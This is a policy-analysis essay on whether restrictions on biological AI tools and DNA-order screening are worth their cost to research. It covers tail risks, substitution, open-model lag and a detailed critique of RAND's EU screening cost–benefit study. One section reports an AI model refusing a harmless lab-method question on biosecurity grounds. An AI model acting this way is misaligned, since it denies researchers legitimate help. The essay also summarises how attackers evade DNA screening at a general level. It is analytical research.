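The 2025 survey contains one of the few numerical estimates of how much restrictions could reduce the risk. The experts' median estimate was 1.25% a year if AI had enabled half of non-experts to produce an influenza virus. It fell to 0.4%, close to the starting level of 0.3%, if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added.

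The nine-tenths figure is encouraging, but it applies to a package of measures across the whole industry. In the institute's more detailed description, the AI safeguards also required the weights of leading models to stay closed. An analyst can't apply the figure to one developer's decision to vet the users of one protein model while other developers' tools remain available. Respondents were also judging measures that they had to imagine working. Nobody has compared attempted attacks with and without such a restriction, and there are too few attempts to do so.

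### Why events that never happened can dominate the average

The accounting rule requires the average number of deaths, which is unusually hard to estimate for epidemics and attacks. One new war or epidemic can kill more people than all the earlier ones combined, whereas adding one more adult to a sample of 1,000 hardly changes the average height. Statisticians say that death tolls like these have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare, but much less rare than for something like height.

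The median estimate can be far below the mean. Righetti's figure of 14,000 deaths a year is the median of a simulation with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. If the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that a value ten times too high is about as likely as one ten times too low, the mean is around four times the median. Expected value calculations use the mean, so entering 14,000 would understate Righetti's own estimate of the risk.

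#### The power law in Millett and Snyder-Beattie

Many heavy tails roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than *x* people is

*P(deaths > x) = x*^(−*α*)

A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took *α* = 0.5 from earlier work on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. At that value, an attack ten times as large is only about three times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds about three times as much to the average as the one before it, and the average grows without limit, as it does for any *α* of 1 or less.

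The number of people on Earth limits how many an attack can kill. With a maximum of eight billion deaths, the average under this power law is about 179,000 deaths per attack, and attacks that kill over a million people account for more than 99% of that average. With a maximum of ten million deaths, the average falls to about 6,300. The estimate therefore differs by a factor of 28 depending on which maximum the analyst considers possible, although no attack has come near either one.

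The absence of past catastrophes offers little reassurance under such a law. Only one attack in 1,000 would kill more than a million people, so there would be a 96% chance that none of 42 incidents did.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the power law to estimate the risk of extinction. They assumed one attack a year, calculated that about 14 in a million attacks would kill more than five billion people, and guessed that a tenth of those would lead to extinction, which gives a risk of 1.4 in a million a year. The same method with data on 97 wars gave 0.5 in a million. A separate calculation, based on laboratory-accident estimates for altered flu viruses, gave between 0.016 and 0.8 in a million. They also used a 2008 conference survey, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%, or roughly 200 in a million a year. That is more than 10,000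 times their lowest figure. They describe all of these estimates as rough first guesses.

The main objection is that the power law fits the record of biological attacks badly. It implies that every attack kills someone and that about 13 of 42 kill more than ten people, whereas only one of the 42 recorded incidents killed anybody. Many of the others were hoaxes or threats. Counting only fatal attacks would cut the estimate about fortyfold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also took a value of *α* derived from casualties, which include the injured, and applied it to deaths. There is also no strong reason to expect a pattern found in attacks with dozens of victims to hold for attacks with billions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie worry that the estimate may instead be too low, because historical data can't reflect technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build.

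They then estimated the cost-effectiveness of prevention, assuming that $250 billion spent on health systems over a century would cut the risk of extinction by 1% and counting 1.6 million years of future human life. Even under their lowest risk estimate, reducing extinction risk was at least 100 times as cost-effective as preventing smaller attacks. When they discounted the future at 1% to 5% a year, their conservative models gave a cost of at least $110,000 per life-year, slightly more than the $100,000 that rich countries often treat as the limit for health spending. Prevention met that standard only under the survey's much higher risk estimate.

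#### Fits to historical epidemics

Natural epidemics provide far more data than attacks, and they have heavy tails too. In *Tail risk of contagious diseases* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb examined 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years, each with more than 1,000 deaths. The tail was so heavy that the theoretical average was infinite, so they had to cap deaths at the world's population to get a usable figure. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marco Marani and colleagues studied epidemics since 1600, measuring deaths relative to population and duration. They found an *α* of about 0.71, again below 1, and estimated the chance of a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 at about 2% in any year.

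Ancient death tolls are often little better than guesses. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by varying the numbers at random, and the heavy tail remained. A harder objection to answer is that the past had no antibiotics, few vaccines and poor sanitation. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament faced the same problem. According to Williams, their most common estimate from history was a 0.3% to 0.35% chance each year of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Several teams extrapolated this to 20% or more by 2100. But the median forecasts for natural pathogens were 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts, largely because they expected modern medicine to help.

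These fits also describe outbreaks that nobody designed. They support using a heavy tail for the size of an epidemic once it is spreading, but they don't show how often someone will start one or how much a design tool would change that frequency.

#### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's dismal theorem of 2009, which he developed for climate change, implies that the expected loss from a catastrophe is infinite under certain conditions. Under those conditions, a society should be willing to give up almost everything to make the catastrophe slightly less likely.

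As a simplified example, suppose each further halving of a society's consumption is half as likely as the previous one but does twice as much harm, because people are closer to having nothing. Every halving then adds the same amount to the expected loss, and since there is no last halving, the total is infinite. If each halving were only a quarter as likely as the one before, the additions would shrink and the total would be finite. Weitzman argued that the first case, which has the heavier tail, is the realistic one when we have few observations, because we are then unsure how widely the possible outcomes vary as well as which one will happen.

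William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem holds only if the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. People don't behave as if it does, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains, for example by driving to a shop. If the worst outcome has a finite value, the expected loss is also finite. Weitzman discussed setting a limit on the harm, but the answer then depends heavily on where the limit is set.

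An obvious upper limit on deaths from a biological catastrophe is everyone alive, about eight billion people. Someone who also counts future generations would set the limit far higher, as Bostrom did. An analyst who sets it at ten million, near the top of Righetti's range for a single epidemic, leaves out the events that account for most of the expected deaths under a power law. Two estimates of expected deaths can therefore be compared only if both analysts state the largest event they allowed.

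## Allowing for substitutes on both sides

Substitution shrinks both sides of the accounting rule, but by different amounts if researchers and attackers don't have equally good alternatives. Call the share of the lost research that scientists can replace s_r, and the share of the averted risk that attackers can restore s_a. The rule then becomes

*protection × (1 − s_a) > research cost × (1 − s_r)*

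Substitution multiplies the ratio of protection to lost research benefits by (1 − s_a)/(1 − s_r), where s_a and s_r are the shares of their losses that attackers and researchers can replace. If researchers can replace 80% of what they lose and attackers 50%, the restriction is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as favourable as it would be without substitution. If those shares are swapped, it is only 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times as favourable.

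The table applies these shares to the earlier invented example of a restriction that delays research by a month.

| Researchers replace | Attackers replace | Deaths averted | Deaths from delay | Deaths averted per death caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 1,000 | 1,670 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 500 | 330 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 200 | 830 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 200 | 330 | 0.6 |

If the two shares are equal, substitutes reduce the restriction's safety benefit and its harm to research by the same proportion, so they don't change which is larger. But they don't reduce the cost of running the restriction, such as paying staff to vet applicants. If both shares were 0.99, the restriction would hardly affect science or safety, and nearly all of that money would be wasted.

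### Estimating the shares

Both shares measure value, not numbers of people. If 90% of laboratories switch to another model but regain only half of their lost time, s_r is 0.45 rather than 0.9.

The difference can be larger for attackers. Suppose that 90 of 100 potential attackers are novices who account for 10% of the expected deaths, and that substitutes restore a fifth of the risk from this group. The other ten are skilled and account for 90% of the expected deaths, and substitutes restore four-fifths of the risk from them. Then s_a is 0.26 when averaged over people but 0.74 when averaged over expected deaths, so the restriction keeps about a quarter of its protection instead of three-quarters.

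Small disagreements about a share also matter much more when the share is close to one. Raising s_a from 0.10 to 0.15 removes about 6% of the remaining protection, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 removes half.

### A test of consistency

People who argue about restricting a biological AI tool often assume that either biologists or attackers could easily switch to a substitute, but not both. A supporter may say that a restriction won't hurt biologists, because they can use other models, but will stop attackers, because they have no alternative. An opponent may say that it will cripple biology, because no other model is as good, but won't stop attackers, because anyone can download an equivalent.

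With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the supporter's assumptions make the restriction nine times as favourable, and the opponent's make it a ninth as favourable. Their assessments therefore differ by a factor of 81, even if they agree on the probability of an attack and the value of a drug.

Either of them could still be right, since researchers and attackers have different options. But anyone who relies on a difference between the two shares should state both and explain why they differ. Anyone who can't explain the difference should use similar numbers.

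### Why the shares can differ

Vetting is the clearest reason why researchers would have better options than attackers. A verified scientist regains access to the restricted tool, which raises s_r and, if the checks work, leaves s_a unchanged. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) gives the example of tools that predict how deadly or transmissible an emerging virus will be. Vaccine developers need these predictions, but an attacker could use them to design a more harmful variant. Because their requests may look the same, checking the user can help tell them apart.

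*BioTIER* applies the same idea to chatbots. Of its 542 test prompts, models should answer 144 for everyone and 149 only for verified researchers. The other 249 cover the most dangerous topics, and models should refuse them for both general users and ordinary researchers. Such a scheme depends on reliable checks, because people can fake their credentials, as Larry Wayne Harris did when he used a false letterhead to get plague bacteria.

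Researchers' skills also tend to give them more substitutes than novices have. A trained biologist who loses access to a chatbot still has colleagues, textbooks and specialist software, while a novice may have no good alternative. This supports restricting chatbots more than restricting design tools, because someone who can operate one design tool can probably operate another. Researchers' advantage may shrink, since the Frontier Model Forum reports concern that AI agents will reduce the expertise people need to use specialised tools.

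If a tool is restricted, a drug company can license or build a replacement, while a poor university group may have to settle for whatever is openly available. A lone attacker's resources are probably closer to the university group's than to the company's, but money matters less when the substitute is free, because all three can use it.

An attacker who needs secrecy can't safely consult colleagues or apply for verified access, and even an order to a foreign DNA supplier could leave a record. But a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, so it may suit attackers better than a commercial service does. Privacy rules or company policies may forbid scientists from using the same model. Scientists also compete with other laboratories and want the best tool, whereas an attacker only needs one that is good enough. These differences can make s_a higher than s_r.

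State programmes can hire experts and train their own models, so their s_a is close to one under almost any restriction on public tools. It should be lower for lone attackers. Restricting access should therefore achieve little if most of the danger comes from states, and more if it comes from individuals.

### How many biological tools are open

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI found that 58% of them come with the code needed to run them, 46% with their training data and 23% with open weights. Developers offer 3.8% only through an online interface. Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguard, and more than half of those are leading chatbots. Among the other biological models, 1.4% have one.

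Scientists and attackers who lose access to one of these tools can therefore often find an unrestricted substitute. The proportion of tools with open weights may understate how many substitutes are available, because another laboratory can often rebuild a model whose code and data are public.

The tools that cause most concern are at least as open. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 leading tools in the assessment that Chan and colleagues cite were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for case-by-case follow-up. Eight of the 13 Red tools are fully open-source. Developers could still restrict the other five, but this would help only if no open tool does the same job.

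Restricting existing tools also does nothing to limit future ones. Zakaria (2026) adds in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the assessment and that their developers were spread across 24 countries.

These counts aren't enough to estimate either share, because the tools are not interchangeable. Nearly half of the models in Epoch AI's database design proteins or small molecules, so a chemist has many to choose from, while someone who needs another kind of prediction has fewer. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large general models on specific tasks, and that new biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations. To estimate a share, an analyst would have to measure, for each restricted task, how well people can do it with the tools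 that remain available.

### Filtered training data

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made part of that measurement in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Oxford, tested what happens when developers leave viral data out of an open protein model. They trained models of the widely used ESM-2 type at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on a full protein database and others on versions without viral proteins.

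Filtering the data weakened performance on viral proteins, with little effect on other proteins. One test compared predictions of how mutations change a protein with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that equals 1 for a perfect ranking. From the smallest model to the largest, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 with the filtered data. On other proteins, it rose by 0.232 with the full data and 0.231 with the filtered data. The effect of filtering also grew with model size, which matters because developers keep building larger models.

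Most biologists lose almost nothing under a restriction of this kind, so they have little to replace. The loss falls on virologists. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance on the others hardly changed. This supports the proposal by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues to control a small part of the data and leave the rest open.

Filtering did not always give lasting protection in open-weight models, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it may have to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data.

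The evidence that filtering works is also narrower than the averages suggest. Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. In the largest model, this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident that mutation predictions had got worse. They trained each model only once and studied a single model type. Their tests measure how well a model handles viral proteins, and no benchmark yet translates that ability into a probability of harm. The study shows that a developer can remove an ability selectively, but it doesn't provide a value for s_a.

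### One refused question

The most direct recent evidence on the substitutes available to researchers is an informal comparison, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). In September, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked two Claude models and four leading open-weight models about a laboratory method that breaks open human cells in patient samples so that the remaining microbes are easier to sequence. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, though the question was harmless. All four open models answered, for less than a dollar each. Quick, a molecular biologist, scored their answers between 60% and 85%, and scored the answer from the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%.

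For this question, researchers could replace nearly everything they lost. The test shows little beyond that, because it used only one prompt, and the person who wrote the prompt also graded the answers. One open model scored 60% at one setting and 85% at another, a difference as large as the whole range among the open models. The task was to summarise published research, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would help design a protein. Opus 5 also answered the question, so a blocked user could have switched to another model from the same company. And because the question was harmless, the result doesn't show what attackers could replace.

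Constantinides and Quick themselves call it a "single example". They conclude that scientists in fields the filter treats as risky will need a backup model. A better test would use several hundred tasks from working laboratories, with graders who didn't know which model produced each answer.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers more models, 52 in all. Nearly all of them answered nearly all of the benign questions, and the lowest score was 75%. On the dangerous questions, the most cautious closed model refused almost every time, while the best open-weight model refused less than half the time. SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are free. This position is at least consistent, because SecureBio expects both researchers and attackers to lose little from the safeguards.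 But the test counted refusals and didn't grade how useful the answers were, so safeguards may have made answers to benign questions worse even where scores were high.

### How far open models lag

If open models are always some months behind closed ones, restrictions on closed models still protect people during those months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the lag. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives another for hacking skills. Each lag in the table is the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open model matching it.

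| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

None of these estimates is about biology, and AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities. The estimates suggest a lag of several months for general chatbots, but the lag could be longer or shorter for advice on laboratory work.

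Design tools have a clearer precedent. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without making it fully open or allowing commercial use. According to MIT Jameel Clinic, a team of PhD students then built Boltz-1, a fully open model with similar accuracy. The work took four months, MIT News reports, and they released the model before the end of the year. They also published the whole training process so that others could build on it.

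This replacement appeared quickly because many scientists wanted it. When scientists build an open replacement for a restricted tool, anyone can use it, so their work can raise s_a along with s_r. A dangerous ability that few legitimate scientists need may stay restricted for longer.

Some design tools have no lag. RFdiffusion3 has been open-source since its release in December 2025, and NTI describes it as about ten times faster than its predecessor. Zakaria points out that design tools are so cheap to train that export controls on hardware often don't affect them. Epoch AI finds that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power. If so, controls on the most dangerous data might extend the lag more than controls on chips would.

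### Restrictions as bought time

A restriction on one tool protects people until attackers can get an equally capable one. If a suitable tool is already open, the restriction is too late and buys nothing. Otherwise its value is roughly

*deaths averted = deaths averted per year while it works × length of the lag in years*

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a forum post, estimates that open release of models that significantly help amateurs would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if no such model were open and closed models had good safeguards. At that rate, delaying release by four months would avert about 33,000 expected deaths, and delaying it by seven months would avert about 58,000.

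Righetti's scenario, in which AI helps many more graduates to make a virus, adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. At that rate, the same delays would avert 4,000 and 7,000 deaths. Both calculations assume that the restriction removes all the added risk while it lasts, so a partial restriction would avert fewer. The forum estimate is one writer's judgement, and Righetti's comes from a model built largely on judgement, so an eightfold difference is not surprising. The forum post also argues that open models speed up AI safety research and make society more aware of what AI can do, which could reduce larger risks later.

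Restricting a new generation of models for four months postpones only the risk which that generation adds. Suppose four generations each add 3,000 expected deaths a year, for a total of 12,000. Delaying each generation by four months averts 1,000 deaths, or 4,000 over the whole series. An analyst who applied each delay to the full 12,000 would wrongly credit every restriction with averting 4,000 deaths.

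The time limit applies to the research loss as well. If scientists can use the open replacement, a restriction that slows their work by 1% for four months sets them back little more than a day. Both s_r and s_a rise towards one as open tools catch up. If they rise together, the restriction's protection and the research loss both shrink, and the ratio between them stays the same.

The delay is worth more if people use it to prepare. AISI describes the lag in hacking skills as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before similar abilities become freely available. Biological defences usually take longer to build. The White House policy on DNA screening will take full effect about 11 months after its announcement, longer than any current lag in the table. A few months may be enough to test a model for dangerous abilities or begin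 work on a diagnostic, but not to build a national stockpile of vaccines.

### Users who move to unmonitored tools

A restriction may also push users from a service that the developer monitors to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. The developer then loses the chance to notice a suspicious pattern, ban the user or alert the police. The five suspicious cases that Anthropic disclosed came to light because the users were on its own service.

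Suppose that, without a restriction, 100 potential attackers would use a monitored tool and monitoring would stop ten of them, leaving 90. With a restriction, 20 of the 100 give up and the other 80 switch to an unmonitored open model. The restriction cuts the number of active attackers from 90 to 80, or by 11%, rather than the 20% that an analyst who ignored monitoring would expect. If monitoring would have stopped 30 attackers, the restriction raises the number from 70 to 80 and makes an attack more likely. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many attackers such monitoring stops.

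Researchers who leave create a similar problem because they take their money and expertise to open models, which may then improve faster. The developer they leave also serves fewer biologists, so it learns less about which requests are harmless.

*BioTIER* proposes a minimum standard that all leading developers could adopt, so that users can't simply switch to the most permissive model. A common standard would lower s_a without affecting verified researchers, but it would be hard to enforce on open models.

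Supporters reply that restrictions would still reduce casual misuse, because some people who would ask a familiar chatbot for dangerous help would not look for another model, install it and learn to use it. If the supplier had refused Harris, he might have found another supplier, but some people in his position would have given up.

The reply is plausible, but no study appears to have measured how many people give up. The reply is more persuasive for chatbots than for design tools. In Righetti's model, most of the extra risk comes from a large number of newly capable people with modest skills, so an obstacle that stops half of them would roughly halve that extra risk. Skilled users of design tools are less likely to give up when one tool is unavailable.

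## A worked case: mandatory screening of DNA orders in the European Union

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies to screen synthetic DNA and RNA orders and the customers who place them. EU law does not currently require either. Screening does not restrict AI tools, but it can slow research when a supplier queries or refuses a harmless order.

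Few analyses measure lost research and avoided catastrophe in the same unit. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) does so for this proposal, which makes it a useful example to check line by line. European Commission staff wrote a shorter analytical document for the proposal instead of a full impact assessment.

RAND describes its study both as "commissioned by Sentinel Bio", a philanthropic funder of biosecurity work, and as "independently initiated". It says donors have no influence over its findings. But a funder that worries about pandemics may welcome a result in favour of screening, so the study's inputs are worth checking carefully.

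### How the model works

RAND compared three policies with current practice over ten years. The EU could issue voluntary guidance, make screening a condition of its research grants and public purchasing, or require it by law. Each policy would cover orders longer than 50 base pairs. RAND discounted costs and benefits at 4% a year, but the rate has little effect on whether the benefits exceed the costs, because both fall within the same ten years.

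The model is a spreadsheet with over 200 inputs, and RAND entered most of the uncertain ones as ranges. Each of 1,000 simulations draws one value from every range (for example, a 0.4% yearly chance of a pandemic and a cost of €600 per lost order) and calculates the expected costs and benefits. RAND reports the average of the 1,000 results and the range containing the middle 90%. When the team repeated the simulations with different random numbers, the estimates changed by about 5–10%.

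### The cost to research

Suppliers would refuse some harmless orders by mistake. With help from compliance staff at companies that already screen, RAND predicted that suppliers would flag 0.5% to 4% of orders and release 95% to 99% of those after a review. That leaves between 0.01% and 0.11% of orders wrongly refused. The current rate is below 0.001%, but RAND expects suppliers to be more cautious once a mistake could break the law.

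RAND expects a larger loss, 0.6% under a mandatory law, from orders that scientists never place because they fear legal trouble, find DNA too expensive or move their work abroad. It calculated that the law would add about 20% to the cost of ordering DNA. DNA is usually less than 1% of a research budget, so total research costs would rise by at most 0.2%. The 0.6% is the team's judgement, based on that figure and its interviews, and nobody has measured it. Besides early discussions with EU officials, the team interviewed three suppliers, one screening expert and one user of synthetic DNA.

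Each lost order costs the EU €1,000 on average, with a range of €100 to €3,100. This figure allows for substitution. A scientist who loses an order may make the DNA in the laboratory, find a supplier that ignores the rules, move abroad or give up. If the work moves abroad, the EU loses tax revenue and well-paid jobs. If the scientist gives up, the world loses the benefits of the research, which RAND values at 50 to 300 times what the research costs. RAND counts only the EU's share of those benefits, in proportion to its share of world GDP.

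The total research loss averages €310 million a year, which implies a little over 300,000 lost orders annually.

This total mostly omits delays. RAND's definition of research loss includes delayed work, but its formula counts only orders that scientists never place or that suppliers finally refuse. If suppliers flagged 2% of orders and released nearly all of those flagged, delayed orders would outnumber lost ones by about three to one. At €100 per delay, they would add roughly €90 million a year to the research loss, a substantial increase but far too small to change the result.

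### The value of an avoided catastrophe

On the other side, RAND starts with a 1% chance in 2027 that people accidentally or deliberately cause a pandemic about as harmful as Covid-19. The chance rises as the DNA market grows. Such a pandemic would do between €12 trillion and €28 trillion of harm to the EU, mostly through illness, death and lost output. RAND also includes the research that would stop if a disaster turned the public against biotechnology, so lost research appears on both sides.

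A 1% yearly chance of €20 trillion in harm is an expected loss of €200 billion a year. Most of that risk does not involve DNA ordered in the EU, and screening would stop only part of the rest. RAND attributes about half of the risk to accidents and half to attacks. It expects about half of the accidental risk to come from laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens, whose orders would pass the checks. Screening would prevent almost all accidents elsewhere, for example when an amateur orders a dangerous sequence without understanding it.

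In 2027 the law would avert an expected €2.9 billion of harm, or about 1.5% of the €200 billion. Screening can therefore be worthwhile without being very effective, provided the total risk is very large. RAND also modelled smaller outbreaks, attacks on agriculture and local incidents, but these contribute little to the benefits. If the chance of a large pandemic fell by 10%, the benefits in 2036 would fall by 9.6%.

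### Attackers who buy from foreign suppliers

RAND divides attackers into those who don't know about screening and those who do. The first group orders from a company at random and fails if that company screens properly. Attackers who know the rules look for an EU supplier that breaks them. If they can't find one, some try to import the DNA and others split the order into pieces too short for the rules to cover. Each workaround has some chance of ruining the attack, through poor materials or wasted time and money, and attackers who run out of options give up.

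On these assumptions, the mandatory law stops 35% of attacks (range 23% to 49%). The grant condition stops only 6% and voluntary guidance 1%. Most attackers who get around the mandatory law do so by ordering DNA from abroad.

They would have many suppliers to try. RAND cites a global map of about 1,000 DNA companies in 81 countries. Of these companies, 69 are known to screen, 16 are known not to, and the practices of the rest are largely unknown. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, add that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen. RAND assumes that the EU law would also bind customers, so a researcher who bought unscreened DNA abroad could face penalties. Those penalties would probably deter universities more than terrorists.

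If every attacker found a way round the law, the EU would lose €2.3 billion a year of expected benefits, but the remaining €1.8 billion from fewer accidents would still exceed the law's annual cost of €660 million. However, the accident figure depends heavily on RAND's assumption about how much risk comes from mistaken orders, which is as hard to test as the assumption about attackers.

AI design tools could also weaken screening. RAND describes an experiment in which researchers used open protein-design tools to write variants of proteins of concern. Screening software missed many of the variants until its developers updated it. RAND treats such cases as a small share of attacks and assumes that the rules will keep up with new methods of evasion. If design tools improve faster than the screening software, the 35% figure is too high.

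### The results and the headline figure

The table gives RAND's ten-year averages in millions of euros a year, followed by the net benefit that RAND uses in its summary.

| Policy | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | 90% range of net benefit | Net benefit in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | 38 | 180 | 140 | −40 to 720 | 193 |
| Grant condition | 140 | 920 | 780 | −70 to 3,250 | 1,100 |
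| Mandatory law | 660 | 4,100 | 3,500 | −400 to 14,000 | 4,600 |

RAND's summary gives €4.6 billion as the average annual net benefit of a mandatory screening law, but that is the figure for 2036, the last and most favourable year RAND reports. The ten-year average is €3.5 billion. The summary makes the same mistake for the other two policies, and all three figures are between 30% and 40% too high as averages. RAND's other headline figure, that the law yields about €6 for every €1 it costs, is correct for both 2036 and the ten-year average.

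A government choosing between the policies should compare each with the next strictest. Moving from the grant condition to a law costs another €520 million a year and adds about €3.2 billion of benefits. On these numbers, the law is worth the extra cost.

About 7% of the simulations of the mandatory law produced a net loss, mostly because they drew a low chance of a pandemic. Each simulation calculates an expected value, so it can show a large net benefit even if a pandemic remains unlikely in its scenario. The remaining 93% is therefore not the law's chance of paying for itself in practice. The most probable outcome over ten years is that the law prevents no pandemic and the EU spends about €6.6 billion on protection it turns out not to need. The 7% also reflects only the uncertainty within RAND's chosen ranges, and the true proportion could be much higher if a range is in the wrong place.

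On the other hand, RAND's cost estimate may be too high. It allowed €100 to check the customer behind each flagged order, while some companies report spending about $20. It also multiplied suppliers' direct screening costs to allow for lawyers and bureaucracy, and based the multiplier on a Canadian study of regulation in general.

### How wrong the inputs could be

RAND published break-even values for several inputs, based on the mandatory law's net benefit in 2036. The last column below shows these values recalculated from RAND's costs and benefits for that year.

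| Input | RAND's estimate | RAND's break-even value | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a large pandemic | 1% | 0.06% | About 0.15% |
| Harm to the EU | €12–28 trillion | €1 trillion | About €3 trillion |
| Research that stops or leaves the EU | 0.6% | 11% | 6–7% |

In 2036 the benefits are €5.5 billion and the costs €980 million. Since about 96% of the benefits rise and fall with the chance of a large pandemic, costs and benefits become equal when that chance falls to about a seventh of RAND's estimate. At 0.06%, the benefits would be about €540 million, well below the costs. RAND's published figures don't explain the difference. The law still passes the test comfortably, but the result would reverse if the risk estimate were more than about seven times too high, rather than 17 times.

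RAND also says that the law would fail if compliance, which it defines as the share of EU orders that suppliers screen, fell below 20%. But suppliers probably screen more than that already, since five companies that screen have 45–50% of the global market for synthetic genes. The threshold makes more sense as a share of the orders that suppliers don't yet screen.

IFP, an American think tank, says that roughly 80% of suppliers must screen orders for the risk to fall meaningfully. The two figures are compatible, because when the expected harm is €200 billion a year, even a reduction too small to count as meaningful can be worth more than it costs.

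#### The cost of a lost order

RAND acknowledges that it has not fully priced the long-term damage to innovation. That omission would reverse the result only if the average research loss were about €3.8 billion a year instead of €310 million. Each lost order would then have to cost about €12,000, 12 times RAND's estimate and almost four times the top of its range. With the 2036 figures, the cost would have to be 11 times higher.

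RAND's assumptions about the value of science help show whether €12,000 is believable. Suppose European laboratories that buy DNA spend €50 billion a year on research (an invented figure), and 0.6% of this work, or €300 million, stops or moves. Clancy estimates that each dollar spent on science produces $70 in social value, which is near the low end of RAND's range. If the EU receives about a sixth of that value, it loses roughly €12 for every euro of abandoned research. The loss would reach €3.6 billion, close to the break-even value, only if scientists abandoned all €300 million of work. If they abandoned a quarter and moved or rescued the rest, the loss from abandoned work would be €900 million.

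At the top of RAND's range, where research returns 300 times its cost, abandoning a quarter would cancel nearly all the net benefit. So the research loss could reverse the result only if science is extraordinarily productive and many scientists give up when they could have found another way.

### An epidemic smaller than Covid-19

The most serious problem is in the estimate of harm. RAND says its 1% chance is based on a forecast of an event causing "roughly the harm of the COVID-19 pandemic". But the forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, which covered any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. COVID-19 killed about 20 million. RAND has therefore combined the probability of a fairly broad class of epidemics with the harm from one of the worst in modern times.

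How much this matters depends on the average size of the epidemics in that class. Righetti compared several estimates of how many people such an epidemic would kill. Most averaged between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, and he used 2.5 million in his model, an eighth of the toll from Covid-19.

The next table shows the mandatory law's average net benefit if the harm to the EU falls in proportion to deaths and everything else in RAND's model stays the same. It also shows the result of replacing RAND's 1% with 0.3%, the median expert's baseline in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey before any advances in AI were assumed. The figures are in millions of euros a year, and the first differs slightly from RAND's because of rounding.

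| Average deaths in a large event | Net benefit at a 1% yearly chance | Net benefit at a 0.3% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 3,400 | 700 |
| 10 million | 1,500 | 100 |
| 5 million | 500 | −200 |
| 2.5 million | 0 | −350 |

With Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths, the law only just breaks even at RAND's own probability and costs more than it saves at the lower one. Neither change is extreme, and RAND's 1,000 simulations do not cover the smaller epidemics, because the simulated harm never falls far below €12 trillion.

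The figure of 2.5 million is probably too low for this purpose. Righetti's estimate covers epidemics with as few as 10,000 deaths, so the average for those above 100,000 must be higher. One of the studies he reviewed, based on twentieth-century influenza pandemics, implies an average of about 20 million. Economic losses may also shrink proportionally less than deaths in smaller epidemics, because people still stay at home and governments still close borders.

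RAND also leaves out pandemics much worse than Covid-19, which could account for most of the expected harm if death tolls have a heavy tail. Righetti found that much of the average in his sources came from a small chance of epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. When he excluded those epidemics, the averages fell to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million deaths. An analyst who takes such events seriously could justify RAND's harm figure, or a higher one, but would have to base the argument on those rare events rather than assume that the forecast describes another Covid-19.

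The law looks worth having if large events kill at least 5 million people on average and the yearly chance of one is near 1%. If the chance is 0.3%, the average has to be around 10 million. These conditions are plausible, but they leave a much smaller margin of safety than RAND's headline suggests. An error in the risk estimate is more likely to reverse the result than an error in the cost of research, because the harm estimate may be several times too high, for a reason anyone can check, while the cost of a lost order would have to be 12 times higher to change the result.

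### The British study

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a similar analysis for the United Kingdom in December 2025. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) report in *Competitive Compliance* that the analysis found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States.

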